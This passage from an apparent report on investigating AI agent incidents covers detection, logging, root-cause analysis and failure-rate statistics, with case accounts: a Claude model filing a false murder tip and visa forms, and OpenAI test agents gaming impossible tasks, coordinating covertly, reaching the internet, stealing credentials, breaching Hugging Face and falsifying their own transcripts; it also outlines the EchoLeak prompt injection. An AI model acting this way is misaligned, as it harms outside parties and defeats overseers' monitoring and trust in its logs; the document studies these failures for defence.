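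Anthropic says its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts. The company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In August, it discovered a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems about seven months earlier, in January.

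Anthropic then looked for less serious behaviour, including in tests where it had deliberately given Claude internet access, and published the results on 9 October. In one test, it had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to perform example tasks on random web pages. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic believed Claude had been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

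Its agents had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The article also includes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the newly disclosed incidents in late September.

Press accounts give different dates for 19 of the 20 visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion-site article that cites a State Department official, puts them in August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them in August 2026. Both date the remaining form to May 2026.

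| | False police tip | 19 visa forms | One visa form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July 2026 | August 2025 or August 2026 | May 2026 |
| Detection | 28 September 2026 | Late September 2026 | Late September 2026 |
| Notification | 7 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| Event to detection | 72 days | About 13 months, or three to nine weeks | Four to five months |
| Detection to notification | 9 days | About one to two and a half weeks | About one to two and a half weeks |

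The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. Most of the delay came from failing to detect the problem, so a rule requiring notice on the day of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only nine days.

OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal is harder to assess. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the company was slow to notice the breach or slow to tell anyone. A framework should require developers to publish the date of detection along with the dates of the breach and the notice.

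These searches also distort the incident counts for 2026. Anthropic disclosed more cases in October than in July partly because it had looked in more places and for milder behaviour. Some of the misconduct happened before the summer.

### What a usable record contains

METR had difficulty grading many AI agent incidents because the public descriptions contained too little detail. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards (the reports Anthropic publishes with new models), three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR also could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to catch or chosen not to report.

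Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep and hand over on request. The division is practical, because a report may run to two pages while the logs behind it fill a disk. A record that serves both purposes would have at least these fields:

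| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact saved version of the model, as well as its product name |
| Task and permissions | The full instructions, and the tools, accounts and network access the agent had |
| Action log | Each action and the response to it, with times, and any reasoning the model wrote out |
| Environment | What the agent could actually reach, and what the developer had told it about its surroundings |
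| Safeguards active | The filters and monitors that were switched on, with their versions and settings |
| Exposure | The number of comparable runs or agent-hours, including those in which nothing went wrong |
| Dates and channel | When the event happened, when someone detected it, who or what did so, and when each affected party heard |

The environment field needs to record both what the agent was told and what was true, because the two can contradict each other. In the four cybersecurity cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Someone who read only the instructions might conclude that Claude had no way of knowing it was online. Anthropic's investigation found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Reviewers can only discover this kind of failure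 if the log includes what the agent saw as well as what it did.

Developers may leave safeguards out of the record because they assume the safeguards were working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which Anthropic could trace only through the raw transcripts. If each record had listed the active filters, a simple query would have found the affected chats.

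Exposure is the easiest field to lose because people rarely document uneventful runs. For the police tip, exposure is the number of pages with forms that the model visited during such tests. One false submission in 1,000 of those pages would suggest a recurring problem, while one in ten million would be closer to a one-off.

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA treat a hijacked agent differently from one that oversteps by itself. To tell them apart, a developer also has to save a copy of each page the agent read, since the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

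Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as who approved a change and the risks that managers had accepted. They also warn that existing memory systems for agents may not let an investigator trace what happened when several agents work together. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so a developer should not rely on logs that an agent can edit. The tools and the network can also record each request, in storage the agent cannot reach.

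### How long to keep the logs

The delays of 2026 are a rough test of any deletion schedule. A developer that deleted its test transcripts after 90 days would still have had the transcript of the police tip when it looked on 28 September, 18 days before deletion, but it would have lost the transcripts of the January breach. Even a 12-month limit would have erased the first 19 visa forms, if the State Department official's date is right.

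Reading transcripts probably costs far more than storing them. Even if each transcript took up a megabyte, 481 million would take up 481 terabytes, which costs something like $10,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. One person who spent a minute on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would need about 77 working years. Models therefore have to do most of the reading, and that computing also costs money. A more sensitive monitor flags more transcripts, so staff get more false alarms and have less time for each real failure.

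Privacy is a stronger reason to delete logs. Customers put medical questions, contracts and family disputes into these systems. Replacing names with codes protects them only partly, because researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. A log of a breach may also contain the victim's passwords or files, and anyone who stole the log could repeat the attack.

It makes sense to keep test runs longer than customer conversations. Test runs contain little personal data and produced most of the incidents described here, so a developer could keep them in full for two years or more, with tight limits on who can open them. It could delete the text of customer conversations much sooner, unless a monitor or a complaint had flagged one, and keep a stripped-down log of the agent's actions for longer. The log would include the time, the model version, the active safeguards and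 the outside systems the agent contacted. Investigators could no longer read unflagged conversations once the text was deleted. But the developer could still see from the log that an agent had submitted a form to a government website, and could at least warn the agency.

### Estimating how many incidents a search missed

To estimate how many failures a search missed, a developer can have two teams search the same logs separately. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch carries the mark.

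Suppose the first team finds 12 incidents and the second finds 9, with 4 on both lists. Between them they have found 17 different incidents (12 + 9 − 4). The first team found 4 of the second team's 9, so its detection rate appears to be 4/9, or about 44%. If its 12 incidents are 44% of all that occurred, the total is:

12 ÷ (4/9) = 12 × 9 / 4 = 27

On this estimate, both teams missed 10 incidents. The simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the numbers are small, and it breaks down if the two lists have nothing in common. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman published a version that corrects most of the error:

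(12 + 1) × (9 + 1) / (4 + 1) − 1 = 25

By Chapman's estimate, 8 incidents remain unfound. The estimate has a standard error of about 6, so the true total could plausibly range from little more than the 17 already found to the high thirties. It also depends heavily on the number of matches. With five matches instead of four, the simple estimate would drop from 27 to about 22, and with three it would rise to 36. The teams therefore need to agree beforehand on how to decide whether two entries describe the same incident.

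Both formulas assume that the searches are independent, meaning that the second team is equally likely to find an incident whether or not the first team found it. Real searches often break this assumption because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. An agent that attacks a server triggers errors and alarms, while one that fills in a web form looks like it is doing its job.

Suppose 40 incidents occurred, 20 conspicuous and 20 quiet. Each team finds half of the conspicuous ones and a tenth of the quiet ones, for a total of 12. On average, their lists share 5 conspicuous incidents (half of a half of 20) and 0.2 quiet ones. The simple formula then gives 12 × 12 / 5.2, or about 28 incidents instead of 40. When two searches tend to miss the same events, their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate is then too low, because greater overlap implies more thorough searches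 in the formula. Incidents that left no trace in the logs cannot appear on either list, so they don't affect the estimate.

The estimate can also be far too high if the teams divide the logs between them, because they would then have few incidents in common. Anthropic's successive searches would not suit this calculation, because the later ones covered different transcripts and looked for different behaviour. Two teams that use similar tools on the same logs should treat their estimate as a rough minimum. Methods with different weaknesses would give them a better estimate, such as running a classifier on the agents' transcripts and having an engineer check network records for unexpected destinations.

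### Planting test events

A developer can also measure the detection rate directly by planting failures and counting how many its system catches. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. An AI developer could stage a run in which an agent submits a form to a dummy website that the developer owns, without warning the staff who monitor for such failures.

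Suppose it plants 50 events over three months. The classifiers flag 40 of them, and staff open and correctly record 30 of those. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If the same staff recorded 12 real incidents in that period, about 20 probably occurred (12 ÷ 0.6), with a range of 17 to 26 from the uncertainty in the detection rate alone. The classifiers missed ten planted events and staff missed or misrecorded another ten, so some incidents could still go unrecorded even with a perfect classifier.

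The main weakness is that planted events may be easier to spot than real ones. Engineers plant the failures they can imagine, and before September 2026 few would have thought of a false murder tip. Past incidents make better templates, provided the developer withholds some from the people who tune the monitors. Otherwise the monitors will be tuned to the test events, and the measured detection rate will rise without any improvement on real failures. Someone outside the monitoring team should keep a list of the planted events so that staff don't count them as incidents or report them to a regulator. The developer also has to repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model or the monitor.

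## Investigating a single failure in depth

With good logs, an investigator can reconstruct what an AI agent did, but not necessarily why. The investigator could look for what many similar failures had in common, but has to explain a single failure by studying it closely. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organisations can learn from so little experience. An airline has few fatal crashes and an army fights few battles, but both have to prepare for the next one. The "fewer" in the title covers events that almost happened, or that people only imagine.

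### Getting more from one event

One of the two strategies March and colleagues describe is to experience the event more richly. Investigators collect details that seem unimportant at first, ask people in different positions to interpret them, and judge the outcome against more than one aim. If an agent escapes from a test and reaches an outside server, a security engineer may see a badly configured network, a researcher who trains models may see an agent that ignored its instructions, and a manager may see a test that nobody reviewed. All of them could be right, and each view suggests a different repair.

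The other strategy is to simulate experience. A near-history is something that almost happened. For example, the escaped agent may have found the right password for an account that had expired an hour earlier. A hypothetical history departs further from the record. Investigators might ask what the agent would have done if the server had held medical files. They can check a near-history against the evidence. Hypothetical histories can cover much worse outcomes, but they depend on the beliefs of the people who write them, and those beliefs can seriously hinder learning. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, the uncertainty around rare events encourages wishful thinking, and people are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn.

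A lesson from an investigation is reliable if people in the organisation agree on it, and valid if it is true. Suppose everyone at a company agrees that the agent escaped because of a flaw in a supplier's software. That lesson is reliable, but it isn't valid if the agent would have found another way out. If one engineer correctly suspects this but can't persuade anyone, the engineer's explanation is valid but not reliable, and the company will not act on it.

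A company needs some agreement before it can change anything, so reliability is valuable. But people can reach agreement by dropping explanations that embarrass someone. An investigation report should therefore include any serious minority explanation and the evidence that would support it.

### From timeline to causes

An investigation of an AI failure could follow these steps:

1. Preserve the logs, the settings and a runnable copy of the model before anyone repairs the system.
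2. Build a timeline with two columns, one for what happened and one for what staff knew at the time.
3. List possible causes at five levels: the model, the task, the tools, the safeguards and the organisation.
4. For each cause, ask whether the failure would still have happened without it.
5. Replay the event where possible, changing one condition at a time.
6. State how confident the investigators are in each cause, and what evidence would change their minds.

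The fourth step is difficult when an agent has several ways to reach the same end. If it escaped through one software flaw but could have used another, removing either flaw alone would not have prevented the escape, so neither would count as a cause under a strict test. Investigators can avoid this by testing a broader condition, such as whether the agent could reach any shared service.

Unlike people who study plane crashes, AI investigators can replay a failure by running the same model again in a sealed copy of the environment, with dummy targets. One replay proves little, because a model can act differently each time. If the original behaviour was rare, even a hundred replays from the beginning may not produce it, so it often makes more sense to restart from just before the agent's decision. Suppose the agent attacks the dummy server in 60 of 100 restarted runs when it has a message from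 another agent urging it on, but in only 15 of 100 when investigators remove the message. The message probably influenced the decision, although the 15 attacks without it need another explanation.

### Single causes and whole systems

Traditional root-cause analysis works backwards from the failure. In its simplest form, investigators ask "why?" about five times and fix whatever they reach at the end. This is quick and often works for a broken machine part. But it follows a single chain of causes, and the cause it identifies depends on when the investigators stop asking.

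Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a systems approach that treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators map the whole control structure, from automatic safeguards to managers and regulators. For each part, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. An alarm that worked as designed and an operator who followed the written procedure may together have let the accident happen. But this approach takes longer and can produce thirty contributing factors with no indication of which to fix first, though the counterfactual checks and confidence ratings help with that choice.

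Ezell and colleagues adapt this kind of thinking to AI agents. They group causes into three types:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing malicious text.
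- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

In this framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come last in the chain. The types can overlap. For example, a badly specified reward is part of the system, but it also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues suggest classifying a cause under whichever type best helps people find a fix.

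They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The malicious email is a contextual factor, and the failure to filter it is a system factor. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of trusted instructions might solve the first problem but not the second. To tell which error occurred, investigators would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning. They would also need records of Microsoft's patch to judge whether it addressed the right cause.

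The framework has no separate category for decisions by managers and staff, although the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has levels for supervision and for the organisation as a whole. The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to include those levels.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and return a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal store.

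The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving one another notes in the software store. | OpenAI mentions no detection at this point. |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet. | Around this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
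| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store. | An alert leads responders to the test and the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity makes the store crash. | Responders discover the break-in, rebuild the store and close the routes they know about. The leaders in charge of incident response don't recognise the message board's importance. |
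| 7–8 July | Tests resume. Agents find a new route to the internet and set up a new message board. | OpenAI does not detect the new activity. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had exposed online, then break into the company's systems. | OpenAI does not detect the attack. |
| 16–20 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems. | An alert on 19 July prompts an investigation. The next day, OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion. |

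The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI began investigating after an alert about activity inside its own network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It linked the agents to the attack after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion.

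OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, jointly review the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

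The attack lost momentum on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the reviewers had identified as the main coordinators. The reviewers suspect that an outside process shut them down, but don't know which one. This near-history is worth pursuing because nobody had yet noticed the attack at OpenAI, and the agents might have gone further if they had kept running.

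### What each investigator could see

| Investigator | Evidence available | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own servers, staff, test records and training records | It was judging its own decisions. |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 agent transcripts with written reasoning, the main message board, and conversations with nine researchers | They could not run the research model. Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response were outside their remit. |
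| Hugging Face | The intruders' actions on its own systems | It could not see inside OpenAI's network. |

CrowdStrike, a security company assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, also helped OpenAI check its account of what the models did, according to a July update (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI and the reviewers agree on the main story. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another through the software store and attacked Hugging Face because they thought it would help them pass. This agreement counts for less because OpenAI supplied the reviewers' data, commented on their drafts and used their findings in its own report. The evidence from Hugging Face is more independent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write that company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was working out, fairly cautiously, what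 it could do.

### How strong the evidence is for each cause

In the table below, high confidence means that at least two kinds of evidence support the link. Medium means that the evidence is mainly of one kind or that another explanation remains plausible. Low means that the link is mostly a guess.

| Level | Possible cause | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Many tasks were impossible | Transcripts show agents turning to cheating after they judged a task impossible, and the task counts agree. | High |
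| Tools | Agents shared a software store they could write to | Transcripts and server records both show them using it to communicate and reach the internet. | High |
| Model | Training had rewarded cheating and the probing of computer systems | OpenAI found that such behaviour increased during training. The reviewers did not examine this. | Medium |
| Model | Training in teamwork made agents follow strangers' requests | OpenAI believes the habit of improvised teamwork spread from authorised teamwork. One researcher suggested it could explain why agents accepted assignments. | Low |
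| Safeguards | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during these tests | OpenAI says its present monitor would have raised an alarm in time. | Medium |
| Organisation | Staff let a run continue in June, and the board's importance did not reach the leaders | OpenAI's timeline establishes the facts, but not how much difference they made. | Medium |

The evidence about impossible tasks is unusually good. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). This ratio doesn't measure how much impossibility increased cheating, because agents with solvable tasks could finish and leave while the others kept working, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the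 board the longer they worked. A replay that gave every agent the same working time would help separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of working longer.

OpenAI tested some counterfactuals in preliminary experiments. When it used the standing instructions and connecting software from its Codex coding product, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that the sparse set-up for research tests mattered, although OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so their effects can't be separated. The risk of a breach would not necessarily have fallen a hundredfold, because 1% of the 700 attackers is still seven, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way into the company's servers.

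OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim needs similar care because the company expanded the system after it knew what to look for, and because an alert only helps if someone acts on it. In June, responders received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

### Where the accounts differ

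OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions, but the reviewers think the agents were more interested in learning how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't earned. OpenAI had no such check running, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

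The two explanations overlap. The reviewers had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The agents classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as wanting a solution or records of earlier attempts, with many wanting both. The reviewers had no time to check these classifications carefully. The two explanations still call for different repairs. A developer worried about theft would protect the answers, while one worried about agents studying the scorer would also have to make the scorer harder to manipulate.

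The reviewers and OpenAI disagree more sharply about altered records. The reviewers found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had disguised a command or its result. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the reviewers received, or if OpenAI was not counting small tests. A developer should resolve such a disagreement before relying on the same logs to investigate another incident.

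### Hindsight and the first plausible cause

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Investigators who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. To judge the June decision fairly, they would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled and how many had proved harmless. If staff had seen 300 false alarms that spring, letting one more test continue might have been an ordinary decision under a bad procedure.

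Allowing for hindsight doesn't excuse everything, though. The responders had already found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. That finding was much more specific than an unexplained alarm, and a rule could have required them to stop the run on that basis alone.

The repairs of early July show the danger of settling on the first plausible cause. OpenAI found the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, blocked it and removed the shared password. These repairs were sensible and closed the old route, but the agents still had a reason to cheat, and many of them could still write to the same store. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, they got back onto the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

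Sometimes a failure has no single cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who tested each change separately could have ruled them all out.

### Models' accounts of themselves

A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence because it often includes plans that the model's actions alone would not reveal. But Ezell and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. Investigators should therefore check it against what the model did.

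The Hugging Face case allows some checks of this kind. One leading agent wrote that it hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face and the test's target software. When other agents found none, it appeared to lose interest in the attack, which fits its stated motive. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Other agents downloaded a large private dataset from a related hacking test, which fits OpenAI's view that they were looking for solutions.

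Investigators also have to be careful when they use models to analyse the evidence. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other attackers had approved the change.

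The reviewers found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They did find that it had missed a large amount of data and reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Using a model from another developer for part of the analysis would reduce the risk of shared blind spots. People should also read a random sample of the raw transcripts, including some that the model rated unimportant.

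### Near misses that look like success

March and colleagues noticed that a near miss supports two opposite lessons. A near collision between two planes is evidence both that collisions can happen and that the pilots can avoid them. People often prefer the second lesson.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this preference in experiments published in 2008. In one, participants judged the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped disaster by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one whose mission failed. In another, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on despite a likely dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same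 information about the chance of damage.

The participants could learn little from the earlier storms. A rover with a 30% chance of damage in each storm will get through three storms undamaged about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). Its survival would give some reason for confidence if it survived because engineers had strengthened its wheels, but none if it survived because the wind happened to change direction.

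The same question applies to another part of the July incident, in which agents replaced a trusted piece of test software in OpenAI's store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test loaded it, but describes no safeguard that would have prevented this. It would be better for an incident log to say that the attack was ready to work and only the timing prevented it than to record an attempt without consequences. For every near miss, investigators should name the barrier that stopped the harm and say whether anyone designed it to do so. If they can't name one, they should investigate the event as if the harm had occurred.

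### When an independent investigator is worth the cost

The outside review of the Hugging Face breach took three people six days on OpenAI's premises, plus several weeks of drafting. The reviewers used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and were not paid.

Much of this effort proved worthwhile because the reviewers kept pursuing missing data. At first, OpenAI gave them a selected set of transcripts, which grew to about 285. The reviewers took a random sample of messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those to agents in their set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise on a larger scale, confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing and supplied a much broader set. With that set, the reviewers could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. They discovered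 only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. This was one of the review's most important findings, and the reviewers would have missed it if they had accepted the first set.

Comparing the cost of a full investigation with the losses it is likely to prevent helps determine when one is worthwhile. Suppose an investigation costs $3 million, including the developer's staff time, and another breach of the same kind would cost everyone affected a total of $60 million. The investigation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that breach by at least five percentage points. No investigation of a blocked request to a harmless website could save that much, so an internal review would be enough.

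Cost aside, an independent investigator is most useful when the developer's own decisions are among the likely causes, or when other people's safety depends on the answer. The case for one is also strong when the developer wants to resume a dangerous activity based on its own explanation of the failure. All three conditions applied to the Hugging Face breach, whether or not the law required a report.

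The review covered the agents in detail but hardly covered the company's decisions. OpenAI chose the dates under review, which left out the first warnings in May and the attack on its own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions excluded the quality of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it limited the reviewers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the cuts left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit that they made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

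METR has proposed a broader kind of investigation that, according to The Decoder, would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. GovAI, which argues for making such investigations mandatory, points out that the EU does not require them even for incidents that developers have to report.

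American aviation has a workable model. The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the regulator and decides what to examine. Manufacturers and airlines help it collect facts, because they understand the equipment, but they don't take part in its analysis. Federal law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which removes one reason for companies to resist its investigations.

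A developer can agree to much of this in its safety framework before anything goes wrong. The framework should name the investigator and let them set the dates and questions, including questions about management. The developer could still remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but the investigator should be free to say publicly when a cut affects the conclusions. The framework should also require the developer to keep a runnable copy of the model in secure storage. After the July breach, OpenAI locked away the research model, which had done most of the damage, so thoroughly that neither the reviewers nor its own researchers could query it or use it to replay the incident.

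## Estimating failure rates from few or no events

Investigators can explain why one agent escaped from a test, but they can't estimate from that case alone how often agents escape. For that, a developer needs a count of failures and a measure of exposure. The count is usually zero or close to it. Even a count of zero provides some information, because an agent that fails often would probably have failed during the test.

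### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

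p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million runs, so a clean test does not rule out many failures after release.

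The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower. The 95% confidence level means that if the rate were higher than 0.3%, a test of this size would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%.

If the test produces failures, a larger number replaces the 3. For one failure, that number is the expected number of failures, m, at which the chance of seeing one or none is 5%. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives e<sup>−m</sup>(1 + m) = 0.05, so m is 4.74. The same method works for higher counts.

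| Failures recorded | Numerator | Bound after 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.47% | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.78% | 7,750 |

These figures assume that the developer chose the number of runs in advance. Suppose it plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,740 runs in the hope of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 had a 5% chance of passing the original test. The option to extend raises that chance to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

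*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper bounds on failure rates compounds their pessimism. For example, if 1,000 runs contain no escapes, deleted files or unauthorised payments, each type of failure has an upper bound of 0.3%. Adding these bounds gives 0.9% for the chance that a run contains any of the three. But the combined category also had zero failures in 1,000 runs, so its bound is still 0.3%. A developer that cares about the total should calculate its bound directly.

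### Correcting for missed failures

The rule of three bounds the rate of recorded failures, which is the true rate, p, times the detection rate, d. Dividing by d gives the bound on the true rate:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If only 40% of failures are detected, the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 runs with no detected failures is 3/(1,000 × 0.4), or 0.75%. That allows for up to 7,500 failures in a million runs, compared with 3,000 if every failure were detected.

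The detection rate is uncertain. In the earlier example with planted test events, it was 60%, with a range of 46% to 72%. The bound is 0.5% if the detection rate is 60% and 0.65% if it is 46%, so using 46% is safer.

A single average detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. If monitors catch 95% of attacks on servers but only 10% of unwanted form submissions, 1,000 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of about 0.32% for the attacks and 3% for the form submissions. For a kind of failure that the monitors never catch, d is zero, and no number of apparently clean runs sets a bound.

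### Starting from a prior belief

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate seems before the test. The assessor then uses the test results to update the prior into a posterior distribution. From the posterior, the assessor can state a 95% probability that the rate is below some value, which the rule of three does not allow. However, the answer depends on the prior.

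*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a gamma distribution as the prior because updating it requires only addition. The distribution's two parameters, *a* and *b*, act roughly like a record of *a* failures in *b* earlier runs. After *x* failures in *n* new runs, they become *a* + *x* and *b* + *n*.

Two common priors are meant to represent having no knowledge of the failure rate. A flat prior (a = 1, b = 0) treats all rates as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0) gives more weight to low rates. With zero failures in n runs, the flat prior gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n, the same as the rule of three, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.92/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bounds are 0.30% and 0.19%.

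Neither prior contains any knowledge about the agent, yet one bound is over one and a half times the other. The choice of prior matters most when no failures have been recorded, because the bounds get closer as failures accumulate. With one failure the numerators are 4.74 and 3.91, and with ten they are 16.96 and 16.34.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should put what they know into the prior and use the whole posterior distribution, not just its upper end. Cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose a developer's current filter has let through 20 of 100,000 test attacks, a rate of 0.02% with an upper bound of 0.029%. A new filter has stopped all 1,000 attacks it has faced, so its upper bound is 0.3%. A manager who compared the bounds would reject the new filter as ten times worse. But a filter as good as the old one would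 stop all 1,000 attacks about 82% of the time, so the test provides almost no evidence either way.

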